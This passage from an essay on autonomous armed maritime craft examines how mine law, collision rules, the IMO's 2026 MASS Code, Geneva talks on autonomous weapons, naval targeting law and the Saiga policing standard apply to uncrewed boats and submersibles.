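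CAPTOR, the moored American mine that launches a torpedo by itself, is easier to fit into the existing rules. The mine must become harmless if it breaks loose, and its torpedo must become harmless if it misses. Neither rule requires a person to approve the launch. The law of naval mines is therefore evidence against the claim that international law already forbids every weapon that fires without a human decision at the moment of firing. For more than a century, states have regulated such weapons by limiting where and how long they stay dangerous.

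A state that lays anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping, notify mariners of the danger areas as soon as military needs permit, and do its utmost to remove the mines after the war. Sparrow and Lucas point out that the duty to record each mine's position seems to lapse when the weapon can move on its own. But the reason for the duty remains, so they conclude that autonomous weapons must be able to make themselves reliably harmless, either on instruction or after a set period. A timer is safer under water, where an instruction may never arrive.

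Calling a craft a weapon also limits how a navy can use it. A torpedo has no right to pass through a neighbour's waters, can't board a suspected pirate ship and can't take a merchant ship as a prize. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that autonomous weapons could capture vessels in any case, and expect them to play at most a limited part in blockades. A navy can't consistently claim a warship's immunity for a craft while calling it a weapon to avoid questions about who its master is.

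### Whether armed craft would empty the sea

Sparrow and Lucas argue that an armed autonomous craft might curtail freedom of navigation, the right of every state's ships to use the high seas, even if it obeys all these rules and almost never attacks the wrong ship. Shipping companies may refuse to send vessels where such craft operate, even if the chance of an accidental attack is extremely small. Because freedom of navigation exists largely to protect and sustain trade, it shrinks if fear keeps ships in port, whatever the actual risk.

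Sparrow and Lucas argue that the fear may contain a value judgement, in answer to the objection that an irrational fear shouldn't limit anyone's rights. A captain may accept a certain risk of being sunk by a human mistake but reject the same risk from a machine, because she thinks only people should decide to take lives. They also point out that states restricted drifting mines even though the chance of a particular mine hitting a particular ship is small.

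This comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a drifting mine explodes against whatever touches it, while the craft in the argument can tell one ship from another. A right to sail also can't include a right never to be frightened. Naval exercises keep merchant ships away too, and UNCLOS requires only that states use the high seas with due regard for the interests of others. A more reasonable requirement is that a navy count the traffic it scares away as one of the harms of deploying the craft, and give that harm more weight on a busy route than in an empty stretch of ocean.

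The prediction about shipping companies is plausible. From late 2023, many sent their ships around Africa because Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking vessels in the Red Sea, even though most ships that continued through it arrived safely. But those attacks were deliberate and repeated, so we can infer little from them about how companies would respond to a craft that had never hit a civilian ship.

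CAPTOR has met little protest, but Sparrow and Lucas warn that similar weapons that attack surface ships might meet more. They expect opinion to change dramatically the first time an autonomous weapon at sea attacks a commercial or passenger vessel. Even so, they think states will most likely come to accept these weapons, as they eventually accepted the submarine despite the alarm its invention caused in merchant shipping.

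The argument has less force near the platform in the invented case. UNCLOS lets a coastal state establish safety zones of up to 500 metres around offshore installations, and ships must respect them. A guard boat that stays inside the zone mostly deters vessels from entering waters already closed to them. If it patrols ten kilometres out, it is in waters where the fishermen have every right to be.

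### Keeping a lookout

The law may treat an armed craft as a weapon for one purpose and still require it to avoid collisions. The COLREGs apply to vessels, which they define as any watercraft that people use, or could use, as transport on water. A large patrol boat clearly qualifies, but a small craft that carries only a camera may not, and its owner could then claim that none of the rules apply to it. That would put other boats at risk. It is better to read "vessel" broadly here, even if the same craft is not a warship under UNCLOS, because Article 29 defines warships only for the purposes of that convention.

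Rule 5 requires every vessel to maintain "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times, as well as by all other suitable means, in order to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. Sight and hearing suggest a person, so a strict reader may conclude that a computer can't keep a lookout. An operator on shore might be able to, with a good enough picture and live sound from the boat's microphones.

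Sparrow and Lucas prefer a test based on results. They see no reason why a fully autonomous system shouldn't meet the standard if it avoids collisions as well as a ship with a human lookout. This seems right, since the rule is meant to prevent collisions, but the owner then has to prove that the system is that good. A craft that classifies nearby tankers correctly but misses a kayak has not made a full appraisal.

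Keeping a proper lookout also doesn't qualify a craft to judge threats. Sparrow and Lucas ask whether the same test of results could justify letting a machine choose targets. People who see the laws of war mainly as protection for civilians will tend to say yes. Others raise an objection that nobody raises about steering. They see those laws as demands on the person who decides to kill, and think that a machine can't comply with them, however few mistakes it makes.

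### The code for autonomous cargo ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has written international rules for ships that operate to some degree without human interaction, which it calls maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026, and the code took effect on 1 July.

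The code is not binding, and almost every provision uses "should" rather than "shall". It covers cargo ships subject to the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. SOLAS counts any ship that isn't a passenger ship as a cargo ship, but that chapter generally exempts cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and ships that make no international voyages. The code also excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships in non-commercial service. It therefore doesn't cover the Singaporean patrol boats, which are naval craft, or a small private guard boat that stays near one oil platform, which is too small and makes no international voyages. However, the IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. For both kinds of boat, the code matters mainly as a model that governments and courts might borrow.

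Under the code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, and "the master should have the means to intervene when necessary". The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several people can serve as master in turn during a voyage, but only one at a time. The chapter on manning does not limit how many ships one person may be master of.

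Under the code, the people in charge should also be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation before they take over. The navigation override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. These provisions partly answer the worry that a distant master will only take the blame, because an owner who names a master but provides no means to intervene has not followed the code.

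An override doesn't work without a connection, so the code provides for fallback states, which designers define in advance for conditions the ship can't otherwise handle. If communication fails after a security incident, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and stay in it until people can restore secure control. Its response should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. This is reasonable for a cargo ship, which can usually slow down, stop or keep clear. It is much harder for a craft guarding a platform, because avoiding harm to the people in an approaching boat may mean accepting a risk to the people on the platform.

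The security chapter doesn't resolve that conflict, since it is about protecting the ship from intruders, hackers and physical attack. It requires means of detecting an attack and coordinating with outside help, but has no rule on when a ship may use force. The opening paragraph of the risk assessment chapter lists risks to persons on board, the environment and the ship itself, but leaves out people on other vessels. This is probably loose drafting rather than a decision that outsiders matter less, because other chapters mention other ships. But an owner who worked only from that paragraph could leave the fishermen out of the assessment.

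The code should help investigators reconstruct a ship's operations, including its automated decisions. Systems should record enough detail to make this possible and keep the data for at least 30 days. The existing rules on voyage data recorders should apply to every ship under the code, but the code places none of these obligations on navies.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation plans to gather experience with its voluntary code for autonomous ships, develop a mandatory version from 2028, and adopt it by July 2030. The mandatory code would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, the binding duties of autonomous ships come from older treaties such as UNCLOS, the COLREGs and SOLAS, whose drafters mostly assumed that somebody would be aboard.

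### Whether a person must decide on force

A master who can intervene in the steering is not necessarily the person who decides to fire. States have no dedicated protocol on autonomous weapons, but existing law still covers them, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains. The law of armed conflict requires attackers, whatever weapon they use, to aim only at military targets and not to cause excessive civilian harm.

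Some lawyers argue that existing law already requires a human to decide on an attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists precautions that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take, and in their view only people can plan or decide. The wording supports them, but it doesn't specify when the decision must happen. An officer who sends out a craft with orders to attack submarines in a marked area has arguably both planned and decided. The protocol is also a weaker basis for the argument at sea, because its detailed precautions mainly protect civilians and civilian objects on land. For operations at sea, it requires "all reasonable precautions" in line with the other rules that apply. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

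American policy is more specific, though it binds only American forces and the government can change it. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that judgement about how, when and where to use a weapon can be enough, so a person need not approve each shot.

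Under the directive, senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The 2023 version exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment rather than people, including those that defend an uncrewed vessel. A weapon can therefore be exempt from this review even when it protects no one's life. The directive also excludes mines, so whether a weapon is classed as a mine or an autonomous weapon matters for policy as well as treaty law.

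Britain's position is similarly flexible. In 2022, the defence ministry rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Without a definition, outsiders can't easily tell whether a craft like CAPTOR, which an officer places with care and nobody supervises afterwards, has appropriate human involvement.

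The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed stricter rules. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those that target human beings directly. It would allow others only within limits on the kinds of target, area, duration and scale of use, and only where civilians are not present. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

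Most of these limits work fairly well at sea. CAPTOR attacks one kind of military target from a fixed place where civilians are rare. It would fail only the supervision requirement, because nobody can call it back at the last moment. The ban on targeting people is harder to apply. A craft that fires at a fast boat is aiming at an object, but the four people in the boat can be expected to die. The American exemption for weapons that attack equipment depends on the same distinction between people and objects. For that distinction to protect anyone at sea, states will have to treat a small boat with people in it as more than equipment.

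### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference of 16–20 November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Drafts from 2025, read literally, would include CAPTOR, because they described autonomous weapons as ones that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks.

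Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict such weapons. Their proposal failed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

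The delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegates objected to "negotiate". The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before.

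The 163 states that voted for the resolution may not all want a binding ban, because its call for "an instrument" leaves room for a political declaration, and voting for it commits a government to very little. The agreement in Geneva also creates no new duty for anyone who builds or operates an armed craft today. Its practical value depends on whether the states that already build such craft accept the result, and several have just refused to promise that they will.

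Even a binding protocol might leave out much of what happens at sea. The convention's amended protocol on landmines expressly excludes anti-ship mines, so drafters would have to decide whether to make a similar exception for CAPTOR and its successors. Because the convention applies to armed conflict, any new protocol would probably not cover the patrol craft at the platform in peacetime. The MASS Code does not cover it either. The craft's owner would still have to obey the rules on force in law enforcement, which are stricter than those of war.

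## Judging targets in naval war

In war, a navy may sink an enemy warship without warning even if the ship is doing nothing threatening at the time, whereas a peacetime guard may not do this to a suspected smuggler. The navy must still satisfy distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, and proportionality, the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. An autonomous craft that is out of contact must satisfy both using only data from its own sensors.

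### Why ships are easier to tell apart than people

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea because the sea is relatively "uncluttered". Even some opponents of such weapons make an exception for the sea. Drawing on his experience as a platoon leader in Afghanistan, Ramos argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that machines should never decide whom to kill in close ground combat, but allows that they may work in the open ocean.

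Sparrow and Lucas consider warships easier to pick out than fighters on land, partly because ships have signatures that software can compare with a library of known ships. A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a tone at ten hertz, engines and gears add tones of their own, and a hull reflects radar in a pattern that depends on its shape. The task looks easiest under water, because few civilian submarines are as large as military ones or sound like them, and those few work mainly around oil rigs and cables. If robots ever become able to distinguish military from civilian targets, Sparrow and Lucas expect it to happen at sea.

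The small number of ships also helps, because a flagged vessel is more likely to be an enemy when there are fewer other vessels to flag by mistake. Suppose software recognises 99 per cent of enemy warships and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other vessels. If one vessel in ten is an enemy warship, a flagged vessel is an enemy about 92 per cent of the time. If one in a thousand is, the figure falls to about 9 per cent with the same software. The argument that the sea is uncluttered therefore applies in mid-ocean but hardly at all in a busy strait.

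### A missile that hit the wrong ship

Even in nearly empty water, one unexpected vessel can lead to a strike on the wrong target. On 12 December 1988, an American fighter aircraft fired a practice Harpoon missile, with no explosive in it, at an old hulk off Hawaii. The missile hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek instead and killed a crewman. According to Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988), the US Navy said that the missile's path was close enough to the freighter's for the seeker, the part that finds the target at the end of the flight, to guide on the freighter.

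Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports conflicting accounts of a missile strike on a freighter. The navy, which was still investigating at the time, said that the freighter had entered a closed practice area. The freighter's captain said that he was on a course the navy had given him, and that the navy had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the danger area. The article also reports that an aircraft fired the missile from beyond visual range of both ships.

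The Harpoon was not an autonomous weapon, because a person had chosen the target, and a seeker from 1988 is poor evidence about what software can recognise today. The accident is better evidence that a seeker that can find a ship but can't distinguish it from others can seem good enough when everyone believes the hulk is the only ship in the area.

It also shows how quickly information goes out of date. The missile takes less than six minutes to cover its nominal range of 65 miles at 684 miles an hour, and a freighter doing 15 knots moves about two and a half kilometres in that time. An underwater vehicle may spend three weeks out of contact. By the end of that period, its navy's earlier information about nearby ships is useless, so the vehicle has to identify them itself.

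### Neutral warships

Sparrow and Lucas describe four kinds of case in which judging targets would be hard. One is the neutral warship, which an attacker must spare, so the craft has to establish whose warship it is as well as recognise it as a warship. Greece and Turkey, for example, both operate frigates of the German MEKO 200 family and submarines of the German Type 209 family. In a war involving only one of the two countries, very similar ships would be lawful targets or neutrals depending on who owned them.

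Two ships of the same design still sound slightly different, perhaps because one has a worn gear or a chipped propeller. A craft can use this difference to identify a ship only if its navy has already recorded that ship. Otherwise, Sparrow and Lucas say, the craft must draw reasonable conclusions from the ship's past activity and the threat it appears to pose. A track going back to the ship's home port would be good evidence. Satellites and other vessels could supply one, but not to a submersible that is hiding and so can't receive much data.

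Disguise is a lesser problem. Warships may lawfully fly false flags before they attack, but Sparrow and Lucas expect machines to rely on sound and radar outlines, which are harder to fake. Neutrality is harder to deal with because it is a political fact. A government can enter or leave a war overnight without any change in how its ships sound.

### Ships that are out of the fight

A warship that has surrendered is no longer a lawful target. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations lists the usual signs of surrender: the ship hauls down its flag or raises a white one, stops its engines and answers signals, or surfaces if it is a submarine, or its crew takes to the lifeboats. A surface craft with good cameras might recognise several of these signs in daylight. A submerged vehicle that relies on sound can't detect a white flag. It can hear engines stop, but it would hear the same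 thing if they had broken down or if the ship had gone quiet to listen for submarines.

Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships may one day carry a "surrender beacon" that any nearby autonomous weapon can detect. This is attractive because the weapon would only have to detect a signal, not judge whether a crew had surrendered. But the beacon would have to work through water and survive whatever damage made the crew give up. A dishonest captain could also switch it on to escape and switch it off once out of range. And it would protect sailors only if every navy fitted it, including navies that own no autonomous weapons, so the countries that build the weapons would be making others pay part of the cost of making them safe.

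The third hard case is a ship so badly damaged that it can't fight and perhaps can't signal surrender. Sparrow and Lucas hold that such a ship may not be a morally legitimate target, even if it is still a legal one, because killing its crew gains almost nothing. A machine would have to detect whether the weapons still work and whether anyone can still fire them. A camera can show a fire or a steep list, and a receiver can show that the ship's radar is off, but a ship in that state may still have a working missile launcher.

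People also find it hard to tell when a ship can no longer fight. In May 1941, British battleships kept firing at the German battleship Bismarck for more than half an hour after her main guns fell silent, while her flag was still flying. Sparrow and Lucas claim only that people can sometimes tell, from what they know about the world and human behavior, and they ask that a machine do at least as well. The standard is modest, though nobody has measured how well people make this judgment.

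In both kinds of case, the answer depends partly on whether the craft is a vessel or a weapon. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is already running towards it, Sparrow and Lucas call the ship's destruction a tragedy but not a crime. A crew that fires after a clear surrender commits a war crime. An officer who releases an autonomous craft as a weapon could therefore say that she knew of no surrender at the time. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that this defence works if the attack comes days rather than hours after the release. They must be right, because otherwise a navy could avoid learning about surrenders by sending its weapons out early. The longer a craft operates after a person last assessed the situation, the better it needs to be at recognising surrender.

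### Merchant ships that help the enemy

The last of the four cases is the merchant ship, which is normally civilian but can become a lawful target. The San Remo Manual lists several ways this can happen, such as carrying enemy troops or "otherwise making an effective contribution to military action". ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) notes that navies have often used merchant ships to support military operations, especially in large wars and mostly for transport and supplies, and that this is unlikely to change.

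The evidence for whether a merchant ship is a target is mostly inside the ship or on paper. A tanker taking diesel to an army looks and sounds like one taking diesel to hospitals. Telling them apart requires the cargo documents, the name of whoever hired the ship, or a boarding party that can inspect the cargo and question the master. Sparrow and Lucas think autonomous craft are unlikely to be able to search ships, so better sensors won't help much. A navy could instead give the craft a list of ships that intelligence officers have already judged to be targets, but the list would go out of date during a long mission.

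Under naval law, targeting is based mainly on the platform, meaning the ship or aircraft, and whether individual civilians are taking part in the fighting matters much less than on land (McLaughlin, 2025, *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*). This simplifies a machine's task, since it seldom has to judge the people aboard one by one. *The Principle of Proportionality in Maritime Armed Conflict* (2020) adds that most of this law is older than the agreements on protecting civilians that followed the Second World War. A rule that looks only at the ship suits a machine, but it may do little to protect civilians working aboard, such as a cook.

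### Attacking only ships that are firing

Sparrow and Lucas, citing a 2006 proposal by John Canning, mention that designers could program a craft to attack only ships that are firing weapons. This restriction would deal with most of the hard cases, since disabled ships can't fire, ships that have surrendered don't, and neutral warships and merchant ships seldom do.

Ships that are not hostile do occasionally fire, though. In 2024, European frigates in the Red Sea shot down Houthi drones and missiles to protect merchant ships. Taken literally, a rule to attack ships that are firing would have made those frigates targets for any autonomous craft in the area. The rule therefore has to be something like "attack ships that are firing at us or at those we protect", and the craft must then work out what the other ship is shooting at.

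The craft must also be able to see the ship. Because the earth curves, a radar h₁ metres above the water can detect an object h₂ metres high only out to roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. For a small craft with its radar at 5 metres and a ship 20 metres high, that is about 28 kilometres. A ship can fire a Harpoon missile from more than 100 kilometres away. The craft would then see the missile but not the ship, and would have to get the ship's position from someone else.

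Sparrow and Lucas say that the restriction would greatly reduce the usefulness of autonomous weapons for strikes and for area denial (keeping an enemy out of a stretch of water). Enemy troopships could sail past unharmed. CAPTOR would break the rule every time it launched, because it attacks submarines that are only approaching. The enemy would also get the first shot, which is tolerable if it hits an uncrewed boat but much less so if it hits a crewed frigate. Navies might accept the restriction for craft that escort convoys or patrol crowded straits during a crisis, but they are unlikely to accept it for submersibles bought to lie in wait.

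A milder alternative is to have the craft consult a person whenever the risk of attacking the wrong target exceeds a set level. This requires a communications link. It also assumes that a craft can estimate its risk of error more easily than it can identify the target, which Sparrow and Lucas point out may be false. If a craft wrongly calculates a 99 per cent probability that a neutral frigate is an enemy, it won't consult anyone.

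A craft could also gather more evidence. The San Remo Manual requires attackers to take "all feasible measures" to find out whether anything near the target is not a military objective. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own people, so Sparrow and Lucas suggest that the duty may be heavier for a craft with nobody aboard. It could release sensor buoys, switch on active sonar, or surface for a better look, although each would reveal a craft that depends on hiding.

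### Weighing harm against military gain

Even if the craft correctly identifies a lawful target, attacking it may be disproportionate. Judging proportionality is partly arithmetic. Suppose a torpedo has a 60 per cent chance of sinking a supply ship, which would kill 15 of its civilian crew, and will otherwise damage the ship and kill two. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 2, or 9.8. Software can do this calculation faster than an officer, but at sea its inputs will often be poor because it is hard to predict whether a particular hit will sink a ship or only damage it.

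The arithmetic gives a number of deaths but doesn't show whether that number is excessive. If sinking the ship delays the enemy's fuel by two days, somebody has to compare ten lives with two days of delay, and no unit measures both. The two don't seem equal either. If they were, one extra hour of delay would be enough to favour the attack, and few people would think it is. Philosophers call such things incommensurable. People still compare them and defend the result with reasons, but they can't calculate it.

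Sparrow and Lucas give two reasons why proportionality may be easier to judge at sea than on land. Fewer civilians are near most targets, so the issue arises less often. Naval battles also involve fewer units with fewer options, which makes it more plausible that a computer could estimate what an attack would gain.

The legal test of proportionality counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects, while the ethical principle, as Sparrow and Lucas understand it, also gives some weight to enemy combatants. They imagine an attack on a base full of enemy troops who pose no immediate threat, after the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. The attack would achieve nothing to justify the deaths, and the same would be true of an attack on a warship in those circumstances. Attacks on crewed ships still happen. TWZ's *The Last Time a U.S. Navy Submarine Sunk an Enemy Ship* (2026) reports that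 an American submarine torpedoed and sank an Iranian warship in March 2026. To give a warship's crew any weight, a machine would need information about how the war is going and what the sinking would contribute to it, which sonar can't provide.

The other harm is to the environment. It is hard to forecast how wind, waves and tides will spread oil and wreckage, and marine ecosystems respond in complicated ways. Even with a perfect forecast, people would disagree about how much a coral reef or a spawning ground is worth, both for its own sake and to the people whose livelihoods depend on it. Sparrow and Lucas expect these judgements to remain beyond computers for many years, and conclude that proportionality is harder than distinction for autonomous weapons at sea. They disagree about proportionality in general. Sparrow considers it a profound barrier to using autonomous weapons ethically,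 while Lucas thinks an important part of their promise is that they might exceed humans' limited ability to judge it.

A designer can always get a result by fixing an exchange rate in advance, such as a number of acceptable civilian deaths for each type of ship. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military use of AI does something similar to the law's vaguer terms, making them more mechanical and apparently more objective. This has an advantage, since lawyers can examine a written rate before anyone dies, which they can't do with an officer's instinct. But the designer still has to weigh civilian deaths against military value, and does so without knowing which ship, crew or week of the war the rate will apply to.

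### Whether good results are enough

If a machine could do all this at least as well as officers do, those who see the rules of war mainly as protection for civilians would accept it, since a civilian is equally safe whether a person or a program spares her. They might even require it if it did better. *Should we stop killer robots?* (Danaher, 2015) gives an example in which a human soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 engagements, the soldier would make 200 wrong attacks and the machine 50. Anyone who still prefers the soldier has to explain how his moral judgement benefits the victims of the extra 150 attacks. These error rates are hypothetical, and no navy has published real ones.

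One answer, which Sparrow and Lucas raise, is that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, even though people fall short of it. It may therefore be troubling to defend a weapon on the ground that it makes no more mistakes than the alternative. But if using force required perfection, nobody could use it, with or without machines.

Those who see the rules as demands on the person who decides to kill have a stronger answer. They argue that if no person is making that decision when the attack happens, nobody has complied with the rules, even if the right ship sinks.

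Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that humans still make the decision, but at a different point. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that such machines inherit their goals from people and can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. It quotes Lucas's view that morality and legality belong to the system as a whole. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller likewise objects that his opponents wrongly assume a weapon "decides" anything. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that machines can displace human decisions without making decisions of their own, and that the law of war was written for human abilities and weaknesses. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, grants them that the most optimistic predictions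 come largely from companies with money at stake, and that nobody knows what these weapons will be able to do in ten or twenty years.

The reply works best for narrow orders, such as laying CAPTOR in a channel that only enemy submarines use. But an officer who sends out a craft to attack "merchant ships supporting the enemy" has judged almost nothing about any particular ship, so it is hard to say who judged the ship that the craft attacks.

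It is also unclear why it should matter to the person killed that a human made the decision. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or another combatant kills a soldier, and ask whether the usual objections apply equally to long-range weapons that people guide. They suggest that combatants have an implicit contract under which they give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings. A machine that can't understand the value of a life is not a party to it. This explains why the objection covers enemy sailors and not just civilians. But the contract seems a poor description of what sailors have accepted, since navies have used mines for more than a century.

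In 2009, radio intercepts, Ramos's snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was there, and he gave permission to fire. They had the wrong place, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. As with the Vincennes, somebody could answer for the mistake, but the story gives no reason to think that a person will choose targets better than an autonomous craft would.

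### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to show that no improvement in technology could close the gap. Strawser had earlier argued for a duty to use uncrewed aircraft, so this was not a general hostility to drones. In Danaher's summary, their argument has two premises:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified, meaning reduced to a complete list of rules.
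2. Moral judgement can't be codified.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise, Purves and his co-authors draw on John McDowell, who held that applying a moral code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however carefully the code is written. Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that moral judgement responds to the details of each case and doesn't rely on general principles at all. Others accept principles but say that people need judgement to apply them. For instance, applying a rule against attacking a ship that has surrendered requires judging whether a particular ship has surrendered. Purves and his co-authors don't settle what judgement consists of. It may require consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions to each other, and they think a programmed computer can have none of these.

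Danaher finds both premises too uncertain to support the conclusion. He points out that a machine can learn from a large set of examples without anyone stating the rules, and that engineers might one day copy how a human brain works. His point about learning has grown stronger since he made it in 2015, because designers now train most image-recognition software on examples. The first premise looks false if "codified" means written out by a programmer. If it means only that the finished software is a very large set of instructions, the second premise needs a new defence, because McDowell was writing about codes that people could draw up and follow.

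Warships have very rarely surrendered in battle since 1945, so designers won't find thousands of real examples to train software to recognise surrender. The software would have to learn from staged or simulated surrenders, and someone would have to label each one correctly, including the ambiguous ones that require judgement.

Another objection is that the narrower a weapon's task, the less it matters whether morality as a whole can be codified. A craft that may attack only submerged military submarines, in a marked area and until a set date, needs far fewer rules than a good person does. Sparrow concedes a related point in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), that claims about a weapon's limits often ignore where people would use it. Even anti-personnel mines can be defensible in a marked and fenced field. Some of McDowell's awkward cases would remain, such as a submarine carrying the wounded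 home after a ceasefire, but there would be fewer of them.

Purves and his co-authors also consider whether machines could be better on balance even without moral judgement. They distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and moral mistakes, and they accept that machines might make fewer of the first two. They answer that people who fight must act for the right reasons, and a machine does not act for reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but is indifferent to the moral difference between targets. Many people would be uneasy about recruiting an army of such soldiers, however well they behaved.

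The unease is reasonable, but it has less force for someone on a ferry, who has more to fear from a well-meaning gunner who can't see well than from a machine that identifies ships accurately. Purves and his co-authors regard it as a serious reason against autonomous weapons, but one that sufficiently better results can outweigh. They accept that it counts against a landmine that selects its targets and not against one that explodes under anybody, since only the first chooses whom to kill. They also accept that the selective mine may still be the better weapon because it spares civilians. By the same reasoning, a navy that is going to mine a channel anyway should lay mines that can tell a ferry from a warship.

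## Using force in peacetime policing at sea

Most maritime security work takes place in peacetime. Coast guards, navies and private companies guard ports, wind farms and cables, deter pirates and look for smugglers. Unlike an enemy warship, a smuggler's boat is never a lawful target merely because of what it is. The police may use force only to stop what someone is doing, only if nothing milder will work, and only in proportion to the threat. They must normally warn people first.

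### The Saiga standard

The leading case concerns the Saiga, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999) describes how a Guinean patrol boat attacked and arrested the ship in October 1997. The tanker was almost fully laden, low in the water and capable of only 10 knots, so the officers could have boarded it without much difficulty. Instead, they fired live ammunition at the ship from a fast-moving boat without giving the required signals. Once aboard, they met no resistance but fired indiscriminately, shot at the engine to stop it, and severely injured two people.

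The tribunal held that officers must avoid force as far as possible and, when they can't, must use no more than is reasonable and necessary. The judgment in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* also sets out the normal order of events:

1. The patrol vessel signals the ship to stop, using sounds or lights that sailors recognise internationally.
2. If the ship doesn't stop, the patrol vessel may take other measures, which can include firing across its bows.
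3. If those fail, the patrol vessel may use force as a last resort.
4. Even then, it must give a warning and make every effort not to endanger life.

In 2026, a chamber of the same tribunal applied similar reasoning to the Heroic Idun, a 336-metre tanker that Equatorial Guinea had seized in 2022. Equatorial Guinea later tried to justify the seizure by saying it had suspected the ship of piracy. ITLOS (2026) distinguished between visiting a ship to check it, which requires reasonable suspicion of piracy or another listed offence, and seizing it as a pirate, which requires some corroboration. Officers should start with the less intrusive measure where they can. Equatorial Guinea made no inquiries in the roughly 60 hours between Nigeria's request to stop the tanker and the interception. Its naval vessel trained its guns on the tanker's bridge and announced "orders to shoot" in case of anything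 suspicious. It never fired, but the chamber unanimously found the interception unlawful.

These judgments bind states rather than companies. A company guarding its own platform relies mainly on national law about defending people and property, but it would be odd if its guard boat were allowed to use more force against a stranger than a coast guard is.

### The unlit boat, step by step

In the invented case, the patrol craft has lost its link to shore, and an unlit boat with four people in it is approaching the platform. The craft must first identify the boat. It can measure the boat's speed and course, and count the people aboard with a thermal camera. It may also detect that the boat isn't broadcasting its identity over AIS, the automatic identification system that large ships must carry. That means little here, because international rules don't require most small boats to carry it.

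Next, it hails them. A loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at one metre produces about 86 decibels at 500 metres if only distance weakens the sound. The engines of a fast open boat may be about that loud to the person steering, so the four may not hear the hail. They may also have no radio or not know the language. The craft can then signal with its siren and lights. In the international code, one short flash, one long and two short mean that a vessel should stop instantly, but a fisherman who never learned the code won't know that.

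The craft can issue warnings without judging intent, because warning a harmless boat does little damage. It has to judge intent if the boat keeps coming after a warning. Silence can mean that the people on board are ignoring an order or that they never received it, and the Saiga standard gives no basis for assuming they are ignoring it.

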